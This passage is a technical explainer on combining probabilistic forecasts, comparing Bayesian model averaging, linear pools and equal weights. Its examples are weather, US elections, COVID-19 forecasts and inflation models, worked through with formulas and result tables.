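A standard approximation shows how much data the weights need. Let $w^*$ be the weights with the best long-run log score, and let $\hat w$ be the weights fitted to $n$ independent outcomes. With $k$ models there are $k-1$ free weights, since the last one follows from the others. Near its peak, the expected score falls with the square of the distance from $w^*$, so the expected loss per forecast is

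$$\tfrac12\, E\left[(\hat w - w^*)^\top J\, (\hat w - w^*)\right] \approx \tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}\!\left(J \cdot \frac{J^{-1}}{n}\right) = \frac{k-1}{2n} .$$

The matrix $J$ measures the curvature of the score at its peak, and $J^{-1}/n$ is the approximate sampling covariance of the fitted weights. A flatter peak makes the weights harder to estimate, but an error of a given size lowers the score less. These two effects cancel, so estimating each free weight lowers the expected score by about $1/(2n)$, regardless of how similar the models are. This result holds even if none of the models is true, provided that all the best weights are positive and $n$ is large enough for the approximation to be accurate.

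With 14 weights fitted on 40 days, the log score on new data is lower than with the best weights by 13/80, or about 0.16 per forecast, which means the fitted weights would give the outcomes about 15% less density. With Hamill's 22 years of data, the loss falls to about 0.003. On the training data, fitted weights score better than the best weights by about the same amount as they score worse on new data, so at 40 days the training score would exceed the validation score by about 0.32.

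The true loss from fitting the weights is higher because forecast errors often persist from one day to the next. The 40 days may contain no more information than 20 independent ones, which would double the loss to about 0.33.

The ban on negative weights works in the opposite direction. Suppose two members deserve equal weights, and on a typical day their densities differ by 30% of the pool's density. After 40 independent days, the first member's fitted weight would have a standard error of about 0.53 if it could take any value. Since it must lie between 0 and 1, it is exactly 0 or 1 about a third of the time. We should therefore expect many zero weights from a short record, even if every member is equally good. But the limits also keep the weights from moving further from their correct values, and in this example they roughly halve the expected loss, from 0.0125 to 0.006.

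Two earlier cases show how rough the rule can be. For Amisano and Geweke's three macroeconomic models, it predicts that the optimal pool updated every quarter will finish about 6.8 points below the best fixed weights in hindsight. The actual gap was 6.8, but the match is partly luck because the approximation is poor in the first few quarters. For Geweke and Amisano's six stock models, the rule predicts a gap of about 26 points, but the actual gap was 3.0. Half of the best weights in that pool were zero, so the rule's conditions did not hold.

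Estimating weights helps a forecaster only if better weights would improve the forecast by more than the errors in estimating them would worsen it. A few weeks of data may be enough to justify favouring a higher-resolution model, but it is never worth favouring one of 14 versions of the same run over the others. Political scientists who have adopted ensemble BMA have even fewer outcomes to fit weights on, which makes it harder for them to judge whether estimating weights will help.

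### Why the average of calibrated forecasts is too wide

With enough data, the cost of estimating weights almost disappears, but another problem remains. Disagreement between the models' means adds $D = \sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\mu)^2$ to a linear pool's variance, but it has the opposite effect on the pool's actual errors. For any outcome $y$,

$$(y-\mu)^2 = \sum_k w_k\,(y-\mu_k)^2 - \sum_k w_k\,(\mu_k-\mu)^2 .$$

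The squared error of the combined mean equals the weighted average of the models' squared errors minus their disagreement, which is the weighted variance of their means. Let $D$ be the average disagreement over time. If each model's variance $\sigma_k^2$ matches its average squared error, the combined mean has an average squared error of $\sum_k w_k\sigma_k^2 - D$. The pool's variance averages $\sum_k w_k\sigma_k^2 + D$, which is too large by $2D$.

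For example, suppose an outcome is the sum of four independent standard normal quantities. Three forecasters each see a different one, and nobody sees the fourth. Each forecaster correctly states a variance of 3. The variance between their means averages 0.67, so the equal-weight pool has an average variance of 3.67. But the average squared error of the pool's mean is only 2.33, so the pool is too wide even though its mean is more accurate than any single forecaster's.

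Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove a more general result using the PIT. The pool's cumulative probability at the outcome is the weighted average of the models' cumulative probabilities, so its PIT is the weighted average of theirs:

$$Z = \sum_k w_k Z_k .$$

The PIT of a calibrated forecast has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. The pool's PIT is a weighted average of its members' PITs, so when the members are calibrated, it varies less than theirs do unless their PITs are always identical. Its values therefore bunch in the middle, which means that the pool's forecasts are too wide. This happens with equal weights, optimised weights and posterior probabilities, as long as more than one distinct forecast gets positive weight.

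BMA avoids this excess width when nearly all its weight goes to one model, but it then loses the accuracy gained by averaging. In one of Gneiting and Ranjan's simulations, three calibrated forecasters each had some private information. The linear pool of their forecasts was too wide, but its average log score on new data was still better than the best forecaster's (−1.92 against −1.99).

The extra width helps when the models are overconfident, and the pool's variance is exactly right when the models' average stated variance is too low by $2D$. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this helps explain why linear pools have so often succeeded in practice. The extra width may have helped the equal-weight pool of macroeconomic models, because those models all gave too little probability to extreme outcomes.

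### Correcting the width at Seattle–Tacoma Airport

Gneiting and Ranjan measured the effect on two-day-ahead forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at Seattle–Tacoma Airport. They had eight runs of a regional weather model, each starting from a different weather centre's data. They turned each run into a normal distribution with its own bias correction and standard deviation. They fitted these and the weights to 500 days from January 2006 to August 2007, then tested the forecasts on the following 559 days. By the rule above, fitting seven free weights would worsen the score by only about 0.007 per forecast.

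They tried two ways of making the pool narrower. The spread-adjusted linear pool leaves each model's centre $\mu_k$ where it is and multiplies the width of its distribution by a common factor $c$:

$$g_c(y) = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{c}\, f_k\!\left(\mu_k + \frac{y-\mu_k}{c}\right),$$

where $f_k$ is the model's original density. With $c=1$ this is the ordinary linear pool, and a smaller $c$ offsets the width that disagreement adds. In the example of the three forecasters, a value of about 0.75 would make the pool's variance match its errors. For the Seattle temperatures, the fitted value was 0.77.

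The beta-transformed linear pool adjusts the combined distribution instead. It takes the pool's cumulative probability at each value and passes it through the cumulative distribution function $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ of a beta distribution, which lives between 0 and 1:

$$G(y) = B_{\alpha,\beta}\!\left(\sum_k w_k F_k(y)\right).$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta=1$ changes nothing. If the two parameters are equal and greater than 1, the transformation moves probability from the tails to the middle. The fitted values for Seattle were both 1.467, which turns a cumulative probability of 5% into about 2%, so the linear pool's 90% interval became a 96% interval. Unequal parameters can also correct a forecast that leans to one side.

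| Forecast | Typical standard deviation (°C) | PIT variance (ideal 0.083) | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single member on the test data | 2.00 | 0.069 | −2.041 |
| Linear pool with fitted weights | 2.15 | 0.057 | −2.010 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 1.79 | 0.070 | −1.961 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 1.77 | 0.072 | −1.960 |
| Ensemble BMA | 1.80 | 0.070 | −1.963 |

The linear pool scored 0.031 higher than the best member, and correcting its width added another 0.049, or about 27 points over the 559 test days. The individual members were already a little too wide in the test period, so the pool's excess width did not come from averaging alone. The corrected pools were still somewhat too wide.

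Ensemble BMA did as well as the corrected pools because it chooses the kernel width and the weights together. Its kernels had a standard deviation of 1.57, while the separately fitted members had standard deviations between 1.96 and 2.21. Its kernels were therefore 0.71 to 0.80 times as wide, close to the factor of 0.77 in the spread-adjusted pool, and the two methods' weights were also nearly the same. This means that little of ensemble BMA's lead of 0.047 over the linear pool comes from how it chooses weights. An equal-weight pool could also use a fitted kernel width, as Hamill's did.

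The correction matters less when the models agree about the mean. Gneiting and Ranjan also combined two models of daily S&P 500 returns, whose forecasts differed mainly in their variances. Adjusting the width raised the average log score on the test data only from 3.469 to 3.470.

A single width parameter, $\sigma$, can't correct every kind of error. Jewson (2004), in *Probabilistic forecasting of temperature*, argues that ensemble BMA uses $\sigma$ to set the average level of uncertainty, to determine how much that uncertainty varies from day to day, and to smooth the distribution. If the ensemble's spread is right on average but its daily changes are mostly noise, a large $\sigma$ would dampen the noise but make the forecast too wide. $\sigma$ also can't correct an ensemble whose members disagree too much, because the mixture's variance includes that disagreement and $\sigma$ can only add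 to it.

Jewson centres the kernels on the members' forecasts, but the published method first applies a regression, which can pull the forecasts towards their long-run average and reduce the disagreement between members. Raftery and colleagues tested this with simulated members whose variance was four times too large. Ensemble BMA's 90% intervals contained 91.9% of outcomes and its 66.7% intervals contained 72.0%. These intervals were still too wide, but much less so than the raw ensemble's range, which contained 91.3% of outcomes when it should have contained two thirds.

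Gneiting and Ranjan caution that the ordinary linear pool may still be the best choice when training data are scarce, because the corrections need estimating too. However, a single width factor needs much less data than a full set of weights. By the rule above, the loss from estimating it is $1/(2n)$ per forecast, so a gain of 0.049, as at Seattle, would offset the loss after about ten independent outcomes. With 13 free weights, the same gain would offset the loss after about 130.

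## Elections and epidemics: many forecasters, few past outcomes

US presidential elections are held every four years, so 50 years of records contain only about a dozen outcomes, but several teams publish a statistical model of each election. *Improving Predictions Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging* (Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward, 2012) introduced ensemble BMA to political science and used it to combine six of these models.

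### Six election models and at most 14 elections

Each model forecasts the incumbent party's share of the two-party vote. For each of the nine elections from 1976 to 2008, Montgomery and colleagues refitted the models on earlier elections. They then used the EM algorithm to fit the ensemble BMA weights to past elections since 1952, which gave them six outcomes for the 1976 forecast and 14 for 2008. The method has five free weights and a common spread, so the 1976 forecast had one outcome per parameter. The researchers left out the usual bias correction because they had so little data.

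Over the nine elections, ensemble BMA had a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 1.72 percentage points, compared with 2.27 for the best single models. Its 67% intervals contained six of the nine results and its 90% intervals contained eight, the closest possible to the targets with nine elections. But nine elections are a weak test of calibration, because intervals with a true coverage of only 50% would still have a 25% chance of containing at least six of the nine results.

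The table gives the weights and errors for two of the elections. Errors are forecast minus result, in percentage points. The last row is a plain average of the six models' errors.

| Forecast | Weight, 2004 | Error, 2004 | Weight, 2008 | Error, 2008 | RMSE, 1976–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 6.33 | 2.74 |
| Abramowitz | 0.00 | 2.20 | 0.06 | −2.37 | 2.27 |
| Hibbs | 0.12 | 1.54 | 0.25 | −1.39 | 2.81 |
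| Fair | 0.48 | 4.82 | 0.00 | −2.02 | 4.01 |
| Lewis-Beck and Tien | 0.00 | −0.41 | 0.17 | −2.64 | 2.27 |
| Erikson and Wlezien | 0.00 | 4.76 | 0.17 | −0.14 | 2.88 |
| Ensemble BMA | – | 2.08 | – | −0.53 | 1.72 |
| Equal weights | – | 2.24 | – | −0.37 | – |

In 2004 and 2008, the model with the most weight made the largest error. Fair's model had almost half the weight in 2004 and overshot by 4.8 points. That one result helped cut its weight to zero for 2008. Campbell's model had the most weight that year and was the only one to forecast a victory for John McCain.

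Ensemble BMA still missed by only 0.53 points in 2008. The weighted average of the models' errors that year was 1.3 points, so the point forecast was probably the median of the mixture. A single distant model moves the median less than the mean.

The weights were also based partly on elections that the models had already been fitted to. On the elections used to set the 2008 weights, Campbell's model had an RMSE of 1.65 and Fair's 2.22, much lower than their errors on new elections. Erikson and Wlezien's model had the worst fit to those past elections, at 2.81, but did almost as well on new ones, at 2.88. A close fit to past elections was therefore an unreliable guide to forecast accuracy.

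### A third more error than the simple average

Montgomery and colleagues compared their election forecasts with the individual models but not with an equal-weight average. Graefe, Küchenhoff and colleagues (2015) reanalysed and extended the study to make that comparison in *Limitations of Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging for forecasting social science problems*. They found that ensemble BMA's error was 33% higher than the equal-weight average's. They also reviewed five earlier studies of economic forecasting. The equal-weight average was more accurate in four of them, and ensemble BMA's error was 5% higher on average.

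Across the two elections above, each method's absolute errors add up to 2.61 points, so the 33% gap must come from other elections or from changes that Graefe and colleagues made when they extended the study.

These are errors of point forecasts, so they are only indirect evidence about density forecasts. If both methods issued normal distributions of the right width, an error 33% larger would lower the log score by log 1.33, or about 0.29 per election, and an error 5% larger would lower it by about 0.05. But a method with a less accurate centre can have the better density forecast if its width is more realistic.

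Montgomery and colleagues did compare ensemble BMA with a simple average in another application, with far more data. They forecast whether each of 29 countries in and around the Pacific would have a violent insurgency in each month of 2010, and fitted the weights to 696 monthly observations from the previous two years. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Ensemble BMA scored 0.04 and the simple average 0.052.

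One of the three models was deliberately crude. Ensemble BMA gave it no weight, while the simple average gave it a third. Montgomery and colleagues argue that anyone who averages equally has to decide which models are good enough to include, whereas ensemble BMA selects them using the data. However, their method also recalibrated each model's probabilities. The model that received 85% of the weight had a Brier score of 0.08 on its own, so recalibration probably accounts for part of the gain.

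Graefe and colleagues advise forecasters to use the simple average unless they have strong evidence for unequal weights. Graefe also works on PollyVote, a project that averages election forecasts from polls, prediction markets, experts and statistical models. *Accuracy of Combined Forecasts for the 2012 Presidential Election* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2014) reports that PollyVote's combined forecast was more accurate than each of its component methods in that election.

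### Pulling the weights towards equality

Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward, who developed the political-science version of ensemble BMA, write in *Calibrating ensemble forecasting models with sparse data in the social sciences* (2015) that it can give models the wrong weights when there are many models and few outcomes. Their remedy is a "wisdom of the crowds" parameter, which the manual for their software, *EBMAforecast* (Hollenbach, Montgomery and Ward, 2026), describes as a minimum weight for every model.

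Mixing equal weights into each round of the EM algorithm has this effect. With $n$ models and $T$ past outcomes, the weight update becomes

$$w_k = \frac{c}{n} + (1-c)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{kt}, \qquad 0 \le c \le 1,$$

where $z_{kt}$ is the estimated probability that model $k$ was the best one for outcome $t$. Setting $c=0$ gives ordinary ensemble BMA and $c=1$ gives equal weights. In between, no model's weight can fall below $c/n$.

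Suppose the ordinary update gives three models weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. With $c=0.3$, each model gets 0.10 plus 70% of its ordinary weight, so the weights become 0.66, 0.205 and 0.135.

The formula can also be understood as adding imaginary elections to the record. If the ordinary weights come from 14 elections, the models have about 11.2, 2.1 and 0.7 wins. Adding two imaginary wins for each model and dividing by 20 gives the same 0.66, 0.205 and 0.135. If $c$ stays fixed, the number of imaginary wins grows with the record, so the pull towards equal weights never weakens. A forecaster who wants the data to eventually determine the weights has to lower $c$ as outcomes accumulate.

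The algorithm repeats the update, so the pull is stronger than a single round suggests. Let $r_k$ be the average ratio of model $k$'s density to the mixture's over the past outcomes. The ordinary update multiplies the weight by $r_k$, so the weights stop changing when

$$w_k = \frac{c}{n} + (1-c)\,r_k w_k, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w_k = \frac{c/n}{1-(1-c)\,r_k}.$$

With three models and $c=0.3$, a model whose ratio settles at 0.95 keeps a weight of 0.30, and one whose ratio settles at 0.5 keeps 0.15. Ordinary ensemble BMA would eventually cut both weights almost to zero. So $c$ limits how much weight a model loses for being slightly worse than the mixture, while still cutting the weight of much worse models.

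Montgomery and colleagues report that the parameter made ensemble BMA more accurate for the 2012 US presidential election and the US unemployment rate. But the election is a single outcome, and a method can beat ordinary ensemble BMA without beating equal weights. The parameter still defaults to zero in Hollenbach and colleagues' software, so users get the ordinary method unless they change it.

### The forecast combination puzzle

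Graefe and colleagues' result agrees with earlier research. *Combining forecasts* (2014) cites Robert Clemen, who reviewed more than 200 papers in 1989 and concluded that equal weights were hard to beat. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this problem the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. Equal weights are one possible choice of weights, so the best weights cannot do worse, yet weights estimated from data often do.

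The usual explanation becomes clear with two unbiased point forecasts. Let their errors be $e_1$ and $e_2$, and let $w$ be the weight on the first. The variance of the combined error is

$$V(w) = V(w^*) + (w-w^*)^2\,\operatorname{Var}(e_1-e_2),$$

where $w^*$ is the best weight. Equal weights raise the variance above its minimum by $(\tfrac12-w^*)^2\operatorname{Var}(e_1-e_2)$, however much data there is. Weights estimated from $T$ independent outcomes raise it by about $V(w^*)/T$ on average. This is the point-forecast counterpart of the cost of fitted weights in the log score.

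Suppose two election models have errors with standard deviations of 2 and 2.5 points and a correlation of 0.5. The best weight on the first is 0.71, which gives a combined error variance of 3.57, while equal weights give 3.81. Estimating the weight from $T$ past outcomes adds about $3.57/T$ to the variance, so the estimated weight beats equal weights only after about 15 outcomes, or 60 years of presidential elections. With six models there are five free weights, and estimating them adds about five times as much variance.

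Wang and colleagues trace this argument to Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis, who showed in 2009 that the simple average should do better when the best weights are close to equal. Graham Elliott added in 2011 that the possible gain from the best weights is often too small to offset the error in estimating them. For short records, Wang and colleagues recommend either the simple average or weights that ignore the correlations between forecast errors, as Hamill suggested for weather ensembles.

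Gerda Claeskens and colleagues extended the argument in 2016 by treating the weights as random, which they are when a forecaster estimates them from data. The combined forecast is then $\hat w f_1 + (1-\hat w) f_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two forecasts and $\hat w$ is the estimated weight. If $\hat w$ tends to be high when $f_1$ is above $f_2$, the combination is biased upwards even though both forecasts are unbiased. The randomness can also increase the combination's variance. Equal weights avoid both problems because they are fixed.

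Not everyone agrees that the weights are to blame. Wang and colleagues also describe 2022 work by Ryan Zischke and colleagues, which finds that in large samples the variability in a combination's performance comes entirely from estimating the models, not the weights. That offers little reassurance when the sample is only 14 elections.

*Getting more wisdom from the crowd* proposes a test of whether a forecaster has enough past judgments to trust a weighted average over a simple average. In simulations, the test gave better guidance than cross-validation.

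But more data may not help if the forecasters' relative accuracy keeps changing. *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2016 American Presidential Election* (2016) lists this as a separate reason why equal weights succeed. The COVID-19 pandemic provided a test, with thousands of forecasts to score.

### Weighting COVID-19 forecasts by past performance

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many research teams and combined them for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) tested whether weights based on past performance improved the combination. They did not use BMA, so their results show whether estimated weights cause problems more generally.

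The teams forecast weekly cases and deaths in each state, one to four weeks ahead. They submitted quantiles, such as the number of deaths that the outcome had a 90% chance of not exceeding. There were seven quantiles for cases and 23 for deaths. Ray and colleagues scored them with the weighted interval score (WIS), which approximates the CRPS:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} 2\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{y \le q_k\}-\tau_k\bigr)(q_k-y).$$

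Here $y$ is the outcome and $q_k$ is the forecast quantile at probability level $\tau_k$. Lower scores are better. If the 90% quantile is 100, it contributes $2 \times 0.9 \times 10 = 18$ to the sum when the outcome is 110 and $2 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 2$ when the outcome is 90.

Ray and colleagues combined the forecasts one quantile at a time, taking either the mean or the median across teams. For the forecasts N(2,1) and N(4,1) from the earlier example, averaging the quantiles gives N(3,1), while the equal-weight linear pool has the same mean but a variance of 2. Unlike a linear pool, then, a forecast made by averaging quantiles does not widen when the teams disagree.

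The untrained versions gave every team equal weight. The trained versions used the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and weighted them by

$$w_m = \frac{\exp(-\theta\, s_m)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-\theta\, s_j)},$$

where $s_m$ is team $m$'s WIS relative to a simple baseline forecast. Each week, Ray and colleagues chose the value of $\theta$ that would have given the combination the best score over the same 12 weeks. A value of zero gives equal weights. For three teams with relative scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, setting $\theta=5$ gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and setting $\theta=20$ gives the best team 0.98.

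BMA weights have a similar form, with the total log score in place of $-\theta s_m$, but they usually become more extreme as the record grows. Ray and colleagues' weights become extreme only if unequal weights improved the recent combined forecasts. Their method also estimates only one number, $\theta$, from hundreds of forecasts. Those forecasts contained much less independent information than hundreds of unrelated forecasts would, because states often had their waves at the same time.

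They developed the methods on forecasts up to April 2021, then fixed their choices and tested the methods on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. They also applied them to national forecasts in Europe. The table compares the trained versions with the equal-weight median.

| Forecasts | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| US, development period | Trained better | Trained better |
| US, new forecasts | Trained worse | Trained better |
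| Europe, new forecasts | Trained worse | Trained worse |

For new US case forecasts, the average WIS was about 2,005 higher with the trained mean and 2,387 higher with the trained median. The WIS is in the units of the outcome, so these are differences in weekly cases per state. There was no sign of such a loss in the development period.

### When past performance helped

The forecasts of deaths show that estimated weights can improve on equal weights. A few teams forecast deaths well throughout, and the trained median beat the equal-weight median in nearly every week. The Hub adopted the trained median as its official method for deaths in November 2021. Ray and colleagues think deaths were easier to forecast because they follow cases, so good models could use recent case numbers to predict a turn. Cases had no comparable leading indicator.

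The models that forecast COVID-19 cases best kept changing. One strong team stopped contributing in June 2021, and the weight moved to Karlen-pypm. In July, this was the only model to forecast the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It then forecast continued growth as the wave began to recede, and within weeks it had the worst score. Another model did much the same in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

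The weights reacted late because nobody can fully score a four-week-ahead forecast until four weeks have passed. A model that predicted the start of a wave well gained weight just as the wave was about to peak. Ray and colleagues calculated the best weights for each week with hindsight, and found that one week's weights were only weakly related to the next week's. More past scores would not have solved this problem, because they reflected a ranking that was already out of date.

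More flexible weighting did not help either. When Ray and colleagues gave each team a separate weight at every quantile level, the average score got worse and the forecast distributions became too narrow. Choosing all the weights directly, instead of through $\theta$, gave similar scores at best and made the results more sensitive to the length of the training period.

Limiting the weights worked better. In January 2022, Ray and colleagues tested caps on the weight of any one team. For cases, a cap of 0.2 or 0.3 greatly improved the average score, mostly near the peaks of waves. For deaths, caps of 0.3 or more made little difference because the trained method rarely gave one team a large weight anyway. A cap of 0.1, which gives the ten selected teams equal weight, did not help with either. The Hub adopted a cap of 0.3, but Ray and colleagues chose it after seeing the outcomes, so new forecasts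 may not improve as much.

In Europe, about half of the teams covered only a few countries. The trained methods used only the ten best teams overall, which left many countries with few forecasts to combine. Ray and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the poor results, and that including every team might have helped.

Equal weighting sometimes failed too when Ray and colleagues used the mean, because software errors or faulty data occasionally led some teams to submit absurd forecasts. If ten teams forecast 100 deaths and an eleventh forecasts 10,000, the mean is 1,000 and the median is 100. For European deaths, the average WIS of the equal-weight mean was about 666 higher than that of the equal-weight median.

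## US output growth and inflation: mixed results when the economy changes

The set of models that best forecast COVID-19 cases changed within weeks. Economies usually change more slowly, but a change can last for decades. Economists call such a lasting change a structural break, and the best-known US example is the great moderation, which began in the mid-1980s. Anyone forecasting the 1990s had to decide how much to rely on data from the 1970s, both to estimate the models and to weight them. Studies that made these choices differently reached different conclusions about how BMA compares with equal weights.

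### How a model keeps its lead after a break

BMA bases each model's weight on the sum of its log scores, and a score from 1970 counts as much as one from last quarter. A model that built up a lead before a break therefore stays ahead until another model's total catches up.

Suppose the standard deviation of a series is 2 for 60 quarters and then falls to 1. One model always forecasts N(0,4), which is right before the break, and another always forecasts N(0,1), which is right afterwards. Before the break, the wide model outscores the narrow one by an average of 0.81 log points per quarter, for a total lead of 48. After it, the narrow model gains only 0.32 per quarter, because a forecast that is too wide loses less than one that is too narrow. The narrow model therefore needs 153 quarters, or about 38 years, to overtake. For nearly all that time, BMA gives the wide model almost all the weight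 and scores 0.32 per quarter below the narrow model, while the equal-weight pool scores only 0.11 below it.

A model's own estimates can also be slow to change. Ten years after this break, estimating the standard deviation from all 100 quarters would give about 1.67. Using only the latest 40 quarters would give the correct value, apart from sampling error. Forecasters call this a rolling window because each new observation replaces the oldest one.

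### Equal weights on models that ignored the break

Jore, Mitchell and colleagues (2007), in *Combining Forecast Densities from VARs with Uncertain Instabilities*, combined 68 small models of US output growth, inflation and the short-term interest rate. Some are autoregressions (ARs), which forecast a series from its own past, and the rest are VARs. Both types include full-sample versions, usually estimated on data since 1955, and rolling versions, which mostly use the most recent 40 quarters for ARs and 60 for VARs. Somewhat under half are full-sample versions. Every forecast used only figures published by the forecast date.

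Jore and colleagues compared equal weights with weights proportional to the exponential of each model's total past log score. With equal priors, these are the predictive-likelihood weights that Eklund and Karlsson proposed, so they behave much like BMA's. In the draft, Jore and colleagues give no total scores for the combinations and measure the combinations' advantage only through calibration tests, including the Anderson–Darling statistic. This statistic rises as the PIT values depart from an even spread, especially in the tails, and a value above 2.5 rejects calibration at the 5% level. The last column of the table is for a single rolling AR model that uses the past two quarters.

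| Forecast | Period | Equal weights | Log-score weights | Rolling AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, current quarter | 1970–84 | 1.35 | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| | 1985–2005 | 5.85 | 2.51 | 1.44 |
| Growth, four quarters later | 1970–84 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 1.47 |
| | 1985–2005 | 5.44 | 2.86 | 0.81 |
| Inflation, current quarter | 1970–84 | 1.52 | 5.34 | 2.80 |
| | 1985–2005 | 2.08 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| Inflation, four quarters later | 1970–84 | 6.08 | 18.03 | 9.83 |
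| | 1985–2005 | 5.61 | 0.77 | 4.10 |

After 1985, log-score weights were better calibrated than equal weights in every row. Before 1985, the two methods were about equal for growth, but equal weights did much better for inflation. For interest rates, both methods failed in both periods. The threshold of 2.5 assumes independent PIT values, which is doubtful for forecasts four quarters ahead because their periods overlap.

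In the published version, Jore, Mitchell and Vahey (2010) say log-score weighting succeeded because it gave substantial weight to models that allow for structural breaks. The draft's weights for current-quarter growth support this. Full-sample models had about 99% of the weight at the end of 1984, and rolling models had practically all of it at the end of 2005. In the published abstract, they describe the resulting forecasts as well calibrated, although in the draft the calibration of the growth forecasts after 1985 was still borderline or worse.

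Another comparison in the draft helps separate the effect of the models from the effect of the weights. Jore and colleagues tested full-sample and rolling versions of a pair of models, one AR and one VAR, each always weighted one half. For growth after 1985, switching to the rolling versions cut the statistic from 8.48 to 2.99 for the current quarter and from 8.16 to 1.66 for four quarters later. The rolling AR passed the test on its own at both horizons. So the poor calibration of equal weights after 1985 probably came largely from the full-sample models in the average. An equal-weight pool of all the rolling models would test this more directly, but the draft does not include one.

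The full-sample pair was poorly calibrated. For most of the last ten years of the data, it put the probability of falling output at 10–20% each quarter. That implies four to eight quarters of falling output in a decade, but output fell in only one quarter.

Favouring rolling models did not always produce well-calibrated forecasts. For current-quarter inflation, rolling models already had about 98% of the weight at the end of 1984, yet the forecasts combined using log-score weights were badly calibrated over the preceding 15 years.

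The log-score weights for 1985–2005 also carried over nothing from the 1970s, because Jore and colleagues counted scores only from ten quarters before the period began. At the end of 1984, the full-sample models had 99% of the weight for current-quarter growth, which corresponds to a lead of about 5 log points. Carrying that lead into the new period would have delayed the move to rolling models. Restarting BMA in 1985 similarly helped it in Amisano and Geweke's study.

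Log-score weights are not guaranteed to beat equal weights on the log score, though Jore and colleagues write that they do so "by construction". These weights move towards the best single model, but an equal-weight pool can outscore every model in it, as it did in Amisano and Geweke's data.

Later work on inflation found a similar problem. *Combining VAR and DSGE Forecast Densities* adds a central bank's DSGE model to a large set of VARs. When the VARs leave out structural breaks, the DSGE model gets substantial weight at short horizons, but the combined inflation forecasts still fail the calibration tests. Changing the weights could not fix this because none of the models allowed for breaks.

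An equal-weight pool also depends on how many versions of each model the forecaster includes. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria* (2008), had 13 models, six of them variants of one type. Equal weights on all 13 would have given that type almost half the total weight, so the bank's researchers put one third on each of three representative models.

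### Ten years of memory for models and weights

Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, ran 31 regressions for each target, output growth and inflation. Each regression forecasts its target from past values of that target and one other series, such as an interest rate, stock prices or the money supply. They re-estimated every model each quarter on a rolling window of the latest 40 quarters and calculated the BMA weights from the same window. Older data therefore affected the models and weights only through the prior.

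The table shows how many of ten tests each method's PIT values passed at the 5% level. The tests check whether the values are evenly spread, are unrelated from one period to the next, and have the same distribution over time. "BMA with simple estimates" pools the same densities as the equal average and changes only the weights. Full BMA also uses Bayesian estimates of each model's parameters.

| Method | Growth, one quarter ahead | Growth, one year ahead | Inflation, one quarter ahead | Inflation, one year ahead |
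|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Full BMA | 7 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| BMA with simple estimates | 7 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Autoregression alone | 7 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Factor model | 8 | 10 | 6 | 9 |

Rossi and Sekhposyan single out the equal average for growth one year ahead and BMA for inflation one quarter ahead. BMA was the only method that passed every test for inflation at that horizon. The equal average passed every test for growth one year ahead, but so did three other methods, including a plain autoregression.

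Neither method passed all the tests. The equal average failed a test for skewness and unusually frequent extremes for growth one quarter ahead and inflation one year ahead. Its inflation forecasts missed changes in volatility at both horizons, and one quarter ahead their PIT values also had the wrong average or spread. BMA's PIT values for growth were unevenly distributed one quarter ahead and changed over time one year ahead. For inflation one year ahead, BMA failed only the test for skewness and extremes.

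BMA's success with inflation may owe more to how it estimated the models than to how it weighted them. With simple estimates, forecasts using posterior weights passed no more tests than those using equal weights one quarter ahead, and two fewer one year ahead. Full BMA used a prior that counted as much as the data, which pulled each coefficient halfway towards its prior value, usually zero. It also widened each forecast to allow for uncertainty about the coefficients. The study did not include an equally weighted average of these Bayesian forecasts, which would have isolated the effect of the weights.

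The equal-weighted average was often better calibrated than the models in it. None of the 31 models passed the Anderson–Darling test for inflation one quarter ahead, but their average narrowly passed. For growth one quarter ahead, only two of the models had PIT values with the right mean and spread, and the equal-weighted average again passed. Pooling would have this effect if the individual forecasts were too narrow, because disagreement between models widens the pooled forecast.

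Some versions of BMA were well calibrated, but a third version, which searched through models with any number of predictors, failed all ten calibration tests for both series one quarter ahead. Its growth forecasts were too wide.

The high pass rates one year ahead are partly due to weaker tests. Year-ahead forecasts made in consecutive quarters overlap, so for most of the tests Rossi and Sekhposyan split them into four sets of non-overlapping forecasts. They use a stricter threshold for rejection because they run each test four times, and each set has only a quarter of the data.

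These tests do not rank the methods by accuracy, since even a vague forecast can pass them all. Rossi and Sekhposyan deliberately did not compare accuracy, so their results cannot show whether BMA or the equal average had the better log score.

### Inflation in three countries

Kascha and Ravazzolo (2008), in *Combining Inflation Density Forecasts*, do report log scores, for forecasts of consumer price inflation one quarter ahead in the United States, the United Kingdom and Norway. They use 13 models. Three are random walks, which assume that some measure of inflation will stay at its latest value or repeat its latest change. The others are two autoregressions estimated on the latest 20 quarters and eight VARs estimated on the latest 50. The table gives average log scores per quarter.

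| Forecast | US (126 quarters) | UK (53 quarters) | Norway (48 quarters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −0.689 | −0.618 | −0.227 |
| BMA | −0.646 | −0.311 | −0.121 |
| Log-score weights | −0.582 | −0.432 | −0.119 |
| Equal weights after dropping the worst models | −0.567 | −0.451 | −0.105 |
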